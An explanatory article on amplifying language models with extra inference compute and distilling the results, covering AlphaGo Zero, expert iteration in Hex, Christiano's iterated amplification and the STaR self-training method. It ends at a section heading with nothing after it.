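# Distilling Long Reasoning into Faster Models, and Whether the Gains Compound

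## What it means to amplify a model, distil it and repeat

Developers amplify a model by using more computation on each question to get better answers. The model writes out longer reasoning, makes many attempts, or searches through possible continuations. Developers then distil the results by training a model on the best of that output, so that it reaches similar answers with less computation. They can repeat the cycle starting from the improved model. The Go program AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human players this way in 2017, and Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the cycle might improve language models too, though it "may plateau quickly". How much each repetition adds, and why the gains continue or stop, are empirical questions.

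### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. The network passes information through layers of connected nodes, and each connection has a strength, called its weight (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The weights make up nearly all of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) writes the loss, the quantity to minimise, as the sum over all positions of −log p(next token | tokens so far). The loss at one position is 0.69 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gave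 it a probability of 0.9.

This first stage, pre-training, uses vast amounts of text. In post-training, which follows, developers may fine-tune the model by continuing the same procedure on a much smaller, chosen set of text, such as questions paired with good answers. They may also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates its own answers and the algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. Amplification leaves them unchanged, but distillation changes them.

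### Reasoning traces and inference compute

Xiang and colleagues give a small algebra question that shows why written steps matter: what is (x² − 1)(x + 1)/(x³ − x) − 1/x at x = π? The expression simplifies to 1, but GPT-4o and Claude, strong models when the paper appeared, never answered correctly when they replied straight away. When told to think step by step, a model can factorise, cancel the common terms and arrive at 1. Those written steps are called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Current reasoning models separate the trace from the reply, and *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) calls the two parts thinking tokens and output tokens.

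Researchers have offered several explanations for the benefit, and Xiang and colleagues favour one about computation. A network of fixed depth can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces a token, so a question that requires a long calculation may not fit into a single step. Each written step adds another pass through the network, and later passes can use the text produced by earlier ones. In theory this greatly widens the range of problems a model can solve, although they acknowledge that the models of the time were reliable only on problems of limited complexity.

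Inference compute is the computation a model uses while it runs. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) distinguishes between using it for one long trace and using it for many separate samples. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how increasing inference compute affected six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, average accuracy rose by 11.7 percentage points when the budget grew from one million to ten million tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge across disciplines, it rose by 11.9 points when the budget grew from 64,000 to five million tokens. On HealthBench, a test of clinical reasoning, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added 0.3 points.

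The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and has a spread of ±11.0 points. The scoring also credited a model if any of its submissions was correct, so part of the gain comes from repeated attempts and would shrink if the model could submit only one answer.

Extra reasoning can also lower accuracy. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, a 2026 paper on two 32-billion-parameter models, accuracy on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, peaked at a budget of 12,000 tokens and then fell. Across 19 open models, *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy rose with more compute and then levelled off, sooner on easy tests than on hard ones. Companies now offer reasoning effort as a setting, and *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) cites a leaderboard of AI agents on which higher effort lowered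 accuracy in most runs. The first half of the cycle can therefore fail before any training begins, because there is no improvement to distil if more inference compute doesn't produce better answers.

### Amplification and the verifier

The term amplification comes from research on AI safety. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed that a person break a hard question into easier ones, pass those to several copies of a model, and combine the replies. The model then learns to predict the combined answer by itself, which makes its copies more useful to the person next time. Their experiments used five toy tasks, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the method as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), where Amp(M) is a human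 answering with M's help.

For reasoning models, "amplification" has a wider meaning. It covers any way of getting better output from a fixed model by using more inference compute, including compute used to read added information. One example is drawing 64 solutions to a problem and taking the answer that most of them reach.

A verifier is anything that judges an output. It can be an answer key, a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves correctly), a proof checker, a trained scoring model, or the model itself. Unit tests, for example, run a generated program and reject it if it returns the wrong number.

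Generating many attempts helps little without a good way to pick the best one. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents organise scattered information, gives an example with GPT-5.6 Terra. Combining three runs by consensus changed the mean score by −0.2 points, and a majority vote changed it by +0.5, neither a real improvement. Picking the best of the three runs using the reference solution added 4.5 points, so the runs included better outputs that consensus and voting did not find without the reference.

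Pass@1 and pass@k measure this difference. Pass@1 is the chance that one sample from a model is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming problems on which OpenAI's early code model Codex had single-sample success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. If samples are independent, pass@k for one problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the single-sample rate. For the second problem, pass@10 is then 1 − 0.83^10, or about 84%. For the third, pass@100 is about 39%.

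The exact value of p is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into that formula biases the result. Chen and colleagues therefore draw n samples per problem (they use 200), count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of k-sample subsets with no correct answer.

The same paper shows how much the results depend on the way a sample is selected. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of the test problems with one sample per problem. Using unit tests to choose the best of a hundred samples raised this to 77.5%, while choosing the sample with the highest average token probability under the model raised it to only 44.5%.

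### Distillation and the round

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the output of a teacher. The teacher may be a larger model or the student itself in amplified form. For example, a small model can learn from worked solutions that a large one wrote. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a trade-off in deployment costs, in which an expensive model explores and checks and a distilled one executes quickly. The simplest form of distillation with a verifier is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which samples many solutions, keeps those that the verifier accepts, and fine-tunes on them.

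A round is one amplification followed by one distillation. For example, a model makes 64 attempts at each of 10,000 problems, checking them against an answer key removes the wrong ones, and one training run on the rest produces the next model. The gains compound when each round makes the next one productive. A plateau is the point after which further rounds add little or nothing.

### Three meanings of "faster"

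Ord's appendix approximates the compute for one answer as the number of parameters times the number of tokens the model generates. A developer can therefore reduce compute by using a model with fewer parameters, having it generate fewer tokens, or both, and "faster" covers all of these.

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 10,000 tokens per question. A student with 10 billion parameters that writes as many tokens needs a tenth of the compute. So does a student that keeps all 100 billion parameters but writes 1,000 tokens. If this larger student drops the reasoning trace and gives only a 100-token answer, it needs a hundredth.

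These savings make different demands on the student. A smaller student can hold less knowledge and skill, but it can still reason at length. A student with a shorter trace has to learn which steps it can leave out. A student with no trace has to do the whole calculation inside the network. The argument of Xiang and colleagues suggests this is impossible for some problems.

A small copy of a large teacher may be useful and take less compute to run, but it continues the cycle only if amplifying it produces better results than its teacher already did. A student the same size as its teacher that needs less text for the same accuracy can use the saved tokens for harder problems in the next round.

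### Two imitation levels

The imitation level is the performance a model reaches by copying its source, before it learns from its own selected output, and this level depends on the source.

Human text mostly records finished solutions. Xiang and colleagues illustrate this with the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, about a line that rotates around one point of a set until it meets another. The solution takes a few sentences and no advanced knowledge, but only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard tools that didn't work, and those who succeeded experimented with the geometry. The published solution shows none of these attempts. A model that copies such text learns what a proof looks like but gets little evidence of how people find one.

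A teacher's traces can include its search, with the false starts and checks. They are also plentiful, and *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025) assembled 1.89 million verified samples from three teacher models. A student that learns from such traces can go well beyond the level of human text using only what the teacher discovered. A gain over the student's own earlier score is therefore not enough to show that the cycle works. The student has to score higher than it would have from copying alone.

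The teacher's score is only a rough guide to that level. In *Improving In-Context Learning with Reasoning Distillation*, Sadeq, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained students on tasks that require finding a rule from examples, and in some cases the students beat their teacher, GPT-4o. The method filtered the training data and added an alignment step after the students had learned to copy the teacher. A student trained on filtered output copies its teacher's better work, so it can score above the teacher's average after only one round of the cycle.

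### A small model of the gains

The gain from a round is the amplification gain multiplied by the share of it that distillation retains. Suppose a hypothetical model starts at 40% accuracy and amplification raises that by 20 points to 60%. If the student retains 80% of the rise, or 16 points, the first round ends at 56%. The gain from the next round then depends on how much amplification improves the student.

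| Round | Accuracy if the amplification gain halves each round | Accuracy if it stays at 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 2 | 64% | 72% |
| 3 | 68% | 88% |
| 4 | 70% | test exhausted |
| Limit | 72% | no limit below 100% |

If each round's gain is half the previous one, the gains are 16, 8, 4, 2 and so on. They add up to 16/(1 − 0.5) = 32 points, so accuracy rises from 40% and levels off at 72%. If the gains don't shrink, the model gains 16 points a round until it reaches the test's maximum score, and then only a harder test could show whether it is still improving.

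How quickly the amplification gains shrink matters more here than how well distillation preserves them. If distillation preserved every gain in full, the limit would rise from 72% to 80%. If it still lost a fifth of every gain, but each amplification gain were 70% of the one before, the limit would be about 93%.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal version of this. It defines the generation–verification gap as the improvement from filtering or reweighting a model's outputs by a verifier's scores. Each round gains at least that gap minus the error of the distillation step, which is 20 minus 4 in the illustration. When Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters judged their own answers to school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. Some of the smaller models' first-round gain was spurious,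 because fine-tuning had only taught them the required answer format.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe self-improvement as a continuous process. In their equations, a model's uncertainty approaches a limit exponentially, which is the continuous version of steady halving from round to round. A wider initial gap between the model's ability to judge answers and its ability to produce them leads to a better limit. The curve closely fitted ten epochs of self-training on the small model Phi-4-mini, whose accuracy on training problems from the MATH set rose from 30% to 45%. Sun and colleagues chose the equations to fit the data rather than deriving them from how networks learn. In both studies the models were small or are now old, and each judged its own work, so the plateaus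 do not imply that training would also plateau if an answer key or a proof checker judged the answers.

### What keeps a cycle going

Whether the amplification gain shrinks depends on where the amplification comes from, what judges the output, and what supplies new problems.

Longer traces, more samples, search and added information stop producing gains in different ways. Sampling, for example, depends on varied answers. Song and colleagues found that pass@k for large k fell over successive rounds even as pass@1 rose, so later rounds had fewer rare correct answers to find.

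The judge determines the quality of what the student copies. Song and colleagues measured gaps below one point on trivia questions, where a model that lacks a fact can hardly recognise it either. External checkers avoid this weakness but exist only for some kinds of task.

Problems also become less useful as the model improves. Selecting among the model's attempts gains nothing if it always solves a problem or never does. At 99% accuracy, amplification can add at most one percentage point, however good the search and the judge, so sustaining gains over many rounds requires progressively harder problems.

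## AlphaGo Zero and iterated amplification

AlphaGo Zero repeated the cycle of amplification and distillation hundreds of times and kept improving. It plays Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. DeepMind's earlier Go programs learned first from human games. One of them, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only from games against itself.

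### The network and the search

The network takes the last eight board positions as input and produces two outputs. The first, p, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The second, v, is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result, where 1 means a certain win for the player to move. The network can play without lookahead by choosing the move with the highest probability.

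AlphaGo Zero amplifies the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. For each move a in a position s, the program stores the network's probability P(s, a), the number of times the search has tried the move, N(s, a), and the average value of the positions it led to, Q(s, a). Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

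Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where the sum runs over all moves b in that position and c sets how much the search explores. Q favours moves that have led to good positions. The other term favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as a move collects visits. A move with a high initial probability therefore gets early attention but loses it if the resulting positions look bad. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program updates N and Q for every move on the path. During training the search ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

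The program then chooses a move according to the visit counts, with probability

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ).

If the search visited one move 1,200 times and another 400 times, setting τ to 1 gives them probabilities of 75% and 25%. As τ approaches zero, the program always plays the most visited move. Silver and colleagues used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game, to produce varied positions, and a value close to zero after that. They also mixed random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search could try moves to which the network had given low probabilities.

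### How the network learns from the search

When a game ends, the rules determine the winner. For each position, z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

The squared term pulls v towards the result. If the network predicts 0.2 and the player wins, this term is 0.64. The middle term pulls the network's probabilities towards those of the search. If the network gave the two moves in the earlier example 30% and 70%, while the search gave them 75% and 25%, this term would be 0.99. It would fall to 0.56 if the network matched the search. The last term, with its own small constant c, discourages large weights.

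The network learns from both the search and the result of the game. The search probabilities depend partly on the network's own value estimates, which may be wrong, but the result depends only on the rules. This matters most at the start of training, when the weights are random and neither of the network's outputs contains any information about Go.

In each round, the best player so far plays 25,000 games against itself, using search for every move. The network trains on positions drawn from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the current best, with both using search, and replaces it only if it wins more than 55% of them. Playing, training and testing run in parallel, so the rounds overlap.

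### The course of training

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero from scratch twice. A three-day run used a network with 20 blocks of layers and 4.9 million games, or about 196 batches of 25,000. A 40-day run used 40 blocks and 29 million games, or about 1,160 batches.

In the three-day run, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match. AlphaGo Zero used four of Google's specialised AI chips, and AlphaGo Lee used 48.

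The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games to measure how well imitation alone would do. It predicted professional players' moves more accurately than the self-taught network, at 54.3% against 49.0%, yet the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Because the networks had the same design, the self-taught player's advantage came from how it was trained.

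The final ratings come from the 40-day run. Silver and colleagues gave each program five seconds per move and rated them on the Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

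AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but was first trained on human games and kept some hand-written features. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, and AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11.

Toby Ord's Forethought essay describes the end of the 40-day run as a plateau, where the network could no longer meaningfully improve its predictions of the search. This is Ord's interpretation, as Silver and colleagues report the run's length and final ratings but do not say that further training would have added nothing.

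### What the 2,130-point gap means

AlphaGo Zero's network is 2,130 Elo points weaker without search. By Silver and colleagues' rule of thumb, a 200-point lead gives a 75% chance of winning, or odds of 3 to 1. Extending that rule to 2,130 points gives odds of more than 100,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search, although nobody could check this by playing matches.

Only differences between Elo ratings have meaning, so dividing 3,055 by 5,185 does not show that distillation retained 59% of the program's strength. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change the ratio without changing how anyone plays. The share retained in one round is the rise in the raw network's rating divided by the search's lead over it at the start of the round. Calculating this requires the raw network's rating throughout training, and Silver and colleagues report it only for the end of training.

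Part of the gap also arises because the search had about twelve times as long per move in the tournament as in the training games, so the network was never trained to copy a player rated 5,185.

Over the whole run, distillation retained much of what the search had gained. Using a single evaluation per move, the network went from playing random moves to within 89 Elo points of AlphaGo Fan, which searched with 176 graphics processors and had beaten the European champion. The network is a "faster model" because it omits the search, not because it has fewer parameters.

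The cycle also didn't need the network to match the search. A better p directs more simulations to good moves, and a better v judges the resulting positions more accurately, so even a partial improvement strengthens the next search. If Ord is right about the plateau, the large remaining gap suggests that distillation failed, because search still found much better moves but the network could no longer learn to predict them. A larger network might have kept improving.

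### Expert iteration in Hex

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed the same method for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They called it expert iteration. The tree search is a slow expert that chooses moves, and the network is a fast apprentice that learns to copy them. The apprentice then guides the next tree search.

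Their experiments on a 9-by-9 board measured the two halves of a round separately. The first expert ran 10,000 simulations per move without a network. After training on 400,000 of its moves, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against it, so distillation had retained nearly all of the expert's strength. When the apprentice then guided the search, the new expert won 97% of its games against the old one. The network halved the search's speed, but this mattered little, since doubling the simulations of the original search gave it a win rate of only 56%.

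This first distillation probably succeeded so fully because an unguided search plays fairly weakly and is therefore easier to copy. AlphaGo Zero's network, by contrast, had to copy a search that its earlier training had already strengthened.

The apprentice's training target also affects its strength. One version learned only the expert's chosen move, while another learned the share of search visits each move received, as AlphaGo Zero does. Both predicted the expert's choice about equally well, but the version trained on visit shares was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger. Visit shares show when two moves are almost equally good, so training can focus on positions where a mistake does serious harm.

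Later in training, apprentices playing without search comfortably beat earlier experts that used search. The final expert also beat MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had won every Computer Games Olympiad in Hex since 2009. The expert won 75.3% of games when both ran 10,000 iterations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex ran 100,000. The training curves had not levelled off when the experiment ended.

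### Trading search for training

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can replace search. Jones trained about 200 Hex networks on boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9 using AlphaZero, a version of the AlphaGo Zero method for other games. On the largest board, ten times as much training compute let a player reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search compute. This trade-off held until the search examined only one position.

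A developer pays for training once but for search at every move, so this exchange is attractive for a widely used program. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same improvement. His explanation for the result is that search has to improve only the current move, whereas training has to improve play across all positions.

The gains continued, but each required more compute than the last. Before players approached perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar results for the games Connect Four and Pentago.

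Each of Jones's training runs also levelled off. He estimated the best possible strength for a given amount of compute by taking the best result from networks of many sizes, not by training one network indefinitely. On boards this small, the strongest networks reached perfect play. Go is far too complex for anyone to know how close AlphaGo Zero came to perfect play.

### Amplifying a person's judgement

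Iterated amplification applies the same cycle as AlphaGo Zero to questions in general, with a person dividing each question among copies of a model. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, compared the two in an October 2017 post, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. The model takes the place of the network, and dividing the question takes the place of tree search.

Christiano proposed iterated amplification for safety reasons. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward, and one that captures what people want is hard to write. He hoped that a system that began by imitating a well-meaning person could become more capable by thinking longer, without acquiring different goals.

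A simple example shows how the rounds could build on one another. Suppose a model has to work out where a particular card ends up after the same shuffle is repeated 64 times. The starting model can follow the card through only one shuffle. For two shuffles, one copy finds where the card is after the first, and a second copy continues from there. Distillation trains the model to give the two-shuffle answer directly. Two copies of the new model can then handle four shuffles, and after six rounds a single model can handle all 64.

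In Christiano's scheme, a model that imitates the person can divide questions in the person's place, because human time is expensive. Suppose the first model imitates one person working alone, and each round lets a person consult two copies of the latest model. If distillation were perfect, the model would match three people after one round and a hierarchy of 2,047 people after ten, and it would take no more compute to run than the first model.

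Christiano calls the limit of this process HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". It is an imaginary person who can consult assistants, each of whom can consult their own assistants, and so on without end. Its ability depends on whether people can divide hard problems into parts that someone can solve in a limited time. Some problems may instead require one person to hold many connected ideas in mind at once. Even if HCH could solve a problem, a real network would still have to learn to reproduce the answer.

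### Whether errors accumulate

Perfect distillation is a strong assumption. In the shuffle example, suppose each round adds a 0.1% chance of error to every new answer. An answer about 64 shuffles combines two answers about 32, so it can contain errors from both as well as a new one. After n rounds, the error rate can reach (2ⁿ − 1) × 0.1%, which is 6.3% after six rounds and more than 50% after nine.

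In the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Charlie Steiner argued that Go limits such errors because somebody eventually wins, even when both players move at random, and that result corrects the network. A model answering general questions has no equivalent signal. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" in this sense and more likely to be stable than his own proposal.

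Another commenter replied that general amplification is grounded too, because at the bottom of the hierarchy someone answers without consulting any copies. In the shuffle example, the bottom is the single shuffle, which the model can follow correctly. Steiner agreed that this helps when collecting training data, but said it does not check each amplified answer the way the end of a simulated game does. The system could also divide a question in several ways and compare the answers. That would catch random mistakes, but copies of one model are likely to share many errors.

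Christiano said the grounding problem partly motivated his experiments. In their 2018 tests on toy tasks, Christiano and colleagues used no external reward and report that the model still learned complex behaviour efficiently, so errors do not have to overwhelm the process. But the hand-written algorithm that stood in for the person divided every question correctly. The experiments therefore did not measure how quickly errors would grow if people or models sometimes divided open-ended questions badly.

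### Ord's argument for language models

Ord's argument in the Forethought essay that language models might improve as AlphaGo Zero did has four steps:

1. A model that has finished pre-training, such as GPT-4o, can take the place of AlphaGo Zero's network.
2. Calling it many times to reason before it answers gives better results than an immediate reply. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are his examples.
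3. Training can produce a new model that gives the better answers without the hidden reasoning.
4. Amplifying the new model gives better answers than amplifying the old one, so developers can repeat the process.

If all four hold, developers get a more capable model that needs no extra compute per answer. Ord thinks each round might take much less time than a new pre-training run. He says the process would arguably be a form of recursive self-improvement that could apply to general intelligence instead of a single game.

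He is far from certain that it would work. He thinks the gains might plateau early, each new model might need many more parameters, each round might take too long, or too many rounds might be needed. Solving the engineering problems could also take years. He regards AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept and does not claim that language models will follow the same path.

The second step holds better for some tasks than others. Ord expects the largest gains on tasks whose solutions can be checked objectively, such as some mathematics and programming. He also notes that many methods reach a point where more inference compute adds nothing.

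Removing the hidden reasoning entirely is hard. AlphaGo Zero's network became a strong player without search, but it remained 2,130 Elo points below the full program. If Xiang and colleagues are right about the limits of a fixed-depth network, some problems will always need written steps. The cycle could still continue if each student shortened its reasoning instead of eliminating it.

The argument's strength depends mostly on the fourth step, which requires the gains to compound. In Song and colleagues' experiments, where models judged their own answers, the gains soon stopped compounding. AlphaGo Zero went through hundreds of batches before its training ended, and several features of Go help explain the difference.

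### What Go provides

In self-play, a program plays a copy of itself, so it always faces an equally strong opponent. Its games therefore remain informative as it improves, unlike a fixed set of mathematics problems. Anthony and colleagues also define expert iteration for tasks without an opponent, but developers who use it on such tasks need another source of suitably difficult problems.

Go also has a search that reliably improves on the raw network. The program can simulate any sequence of legal moves exactly, and running 1,600 simulations gives it many chances to correct a poor initial estimate. A language model has far more possible continuations and no exact way to simulate most of what it writes about. Researchers have applied tree search to language models, but the search still needs a way to judge whether unfinished reasoning is promising. Longer reasoning also doesn't always improve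 an answer.

AlphaGo Zero's training procedure also guarded against the loss of variety that Song and colleagues saw in language models. It used noise and varied opening moves to keep the search from repeating only what the network already preferred. The matches between old and new networks prevented a network from a failed training step from generating the next set of games, although Anthony and colleagues found such tests unnecessary in Hex.

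The exact result of each game may be the hardest of these advantages to reproduce. Answer keys, unit tests and proof checkers can provide a similar signal in mathematics and programming, although a correct final answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. For essays, Ord's Forethought piece suggests generating many drafts, revising them several times and keeping those that seem most original and insightful. A judge who prefers a persuasive mistake to a correct argument will then pass the mistake on to the next model.

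## STaR: a model trained on its own correct explanations

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on its own explanations over repeated rounds, using questions with known answers. Their method, STaR (short for "Self-Taught Reasoner"), was inspired by expert iteration. As far as they knew, nobody had previously used a pre-trained language model's own output to improve it round after round.

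STaR's scores are out of date, but its method is still used. With STaR, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J reached 10.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EvoCoT*, measured 88.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, before training it further. Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSTaR*, list DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 among the reasoning models whose training includes a STaR stage.

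### The algorithm

Paying people to write thousands of worked explanations is expensive. Putting a few examples in the prompt, known as few-shot prompting, is cheap, but it usually gives lower accuracy than fine-tuning a model on many questions and answers without any reasoning. STaR needs a few explanations (ten for one of its tests) and a large set of questions with known answers. Each round has four steps:

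1. The current model reads the worked examples and a question, then writes an explanation and an answer. It does this for every question in the training set.
2. A program compares the answers with the key and keeps the explanations that led to correct ones.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program marks the correct answer in the prompt and the model tries again. If the new explanation ends in the correct answer, the program keeps it but deletes the hint. Zelikman and colleagues call this step rationalization.
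4. The developers fine-tune the original model on everything the program kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

STaR trains every student from the original GPT-J, not from the previous student, to avoid overfitting. Earlier rounds therefore improve later ones only through the training data.

The worked examples, the answer key and the hint amplify the model, and fine-tuning distils the result into a student. The aim is for the student to be more accurate while using about the same compute per answer. It isn't faster in the usual senses, because it has the same number of parameters and still writes an explanation.

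### One question through a round

CommonsenseQA is a set of everyday questions with five options each. One question asks where to find a bowl nestled among other bowls in the kitchen, and the options are refrigerator, kitchen top, cupboard, dishwasher and apartment. GPT-J got it wrong, so STaR left its first attempt out of the training data.

The program then marked "cupboard" as correct and asked again. GPT-J wrote that the answer must be a place with bowls, that kitchens have bowls, and that the answer was therefore the cupboard. Because the answer matched the key, this explanation could go into the training set, with the mark removed from the question. Fine-tuning on it makes the model more likely to write the same explanation when it reads only the question. If the next model answers "cupboard" without the mark, its own explanation replaces this one.

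The explanation is poor, since a dishwasher is also in the kitchen. It passes because the program checks only the final answer.

### A reward of 0 or 1

STaR approximates a form of reinforcement learning called policy gradient. Let p(r, a) be the probability that the model writes explanation r and answer a to a given question, and let the reward R be 1 if a is correct and 0 if not. The expected reward is

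J = Σ p(r, a) · R,

where the sum runs over all possible explanations and answers. Training should change the weights in the direction that raises J most quickly, which is its gradient, ∇J. Only p depends on the weights, and ∇p equals p · ∇log p, so

∇J = Σ p(r, a) · R · ∇log p(r, a).

The gradient of the expected reward is the average of R · ∇log p over the model's own samples, where R is a sample's reward and p is the probability the model gives it. A wrong sample has R = 0 and contributes nothing. A correct sample contributes the direction that makes it more probable, which is also the direction that fine-tuning on it moves the weights. Discarding the wrong answers therefore has the same effect as giving them a reward of zero.

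Zelikman and colleagues name two approximations. Their model writes the most probable token each time instead of sampling, which reduces noise but explores fewer explanations. It also trains for many steps on the same batch, so the data comes from an outdated version of the model. Hinted explanations add a further difference, because the model wrote them after seeing the answer and might never produce them from the question alone.

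### What GPT-J gained

On CommonsenseQA, random guessing scores about 20% and people score 89%.

| Model and training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-J, few-shot, answer only | 20.9% |
| GPT-J, few-shot, with explanations | 36.6% |
| LaMDA (137 billion parameters), few-shot, with explanations | 55.6% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0% |
| GPT-J, STaR without rationalization | 68.8% |
| GPT-J, STaR with rationalization | 72.5% |
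| GPT-3 (30 times larger than GPT-J), fine-tuned on answers only | 73.0% |

STaR scored 72.5%, nearly double the 36.6% that GPT-J reached by imitating a handful of worked examples. The fairer comparison is with the model that scored 60.0%, 12.5 points below STaR, because it also had the answer to every training question.

Part of this gain depended on keeping the worked examples in the prompt during fine-tuning, as Zelikman and colleagues did. When they removed the examples, STaR without rationalization reached only 60.9%, hardly better than training on answers alone, while STaR with rationalization reached 69.9%. Rationalization therefore added 9.0 points without the examples and 3.7 points with them.

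The near-tie with GPT-3 also makes the saving in compute look larger than it is. GPT-3 gave only an answer, while GPT-J wrote a few sentences before answering. An explanation 30 times as long as the answer would cancel the smaller model's saving.

Zelikman and colleagues report only their best CommonsenseQA result, not the score after each round, so their addition experiment shows more clearly how rounds can build on one another. GPT-J had to add two numbers of up to five digits, writing out each column and its carry. Few-shot accuracy was below 1% on two-digit sums and close to zero on longer ones. One round with rationalization raised two-digit accuracy to 32%. After 16 rounds, overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without written steps.

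Without hints, the model generally did badly on sums of one length until it did well on sums one digit shorter. This is a simple form of compounding, since each skill makes the next one learnable. In another experiment, Zelikman and colleagues added longer sums from about the 20th round. The model then solved many sums with nine and ten digits, lengths it had not trained on, but training became less stable.

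GSM8K was much harder for GPT-J, which scored 3.1% with few-shot explanations and 5.8% after training on answers alone. STaR reached 10.1% after 36 rounds without rationalization, and 10.7% with rationalization and ten more rounds. That 0.6-point gain is about eight of the 1,319 test problems.

### Why the rounds stop helping

Zelikman and colleagues attribute the plateau to the problems that the model never solves. These problems always earn zero reward, so they provide no training signal. Without hints, the model stops improving once it stops solving new problems.

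Rationalization was meant to remove this limit, but on GSM8K it hardly did. Hinted explanations covered only 0.5% of the training problems there, compared with 8.5% on CommonsenseQA. A likely reason is that one sentence can connect a question to an answer like "cupboard", whereas a math word problem needs a chain of calculations that the model must still work out even when it is given the final number.

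Zelikman and colleagues also tried drawing more varied samples from the model. This produced more correct answers, but more of them came from wrong reasoning, the trained models were worse, and the written steps eventually became meaningless. Koh and colleagues note that several later versions of STaR nevertheless dropped the hint and drew more samples.

STaR also needs a model that already has some ability at the task. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not begin improving even on addition, because its few-shot answers were no better than chance. Newer models can fail in the same way. None of the STaR variants that Koh and colleagues tested improved Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, so they used Qwen 2.5 3B for that test.

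STaR spends much of its training on problems the model already solves, long before the model runs out of solvable ones. Koh and colleagues found that, over ten rounds on a set of science questions, the model trained on easy questions 10 to 13 times each and on hard ones once or twice. The imbalance persisted across six datasets, where 91.2% of the questions in the most-trained quarter were still in that quarter three rounds later.

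AdaSTaR chooses the questions it has used least recently, starting with the hardest of these, and mixes in easier ones while the model is weak. Choosing questions this way gave the best accuracy on all six tests and used 58.6% less training compute on average than the most accurate alternative.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

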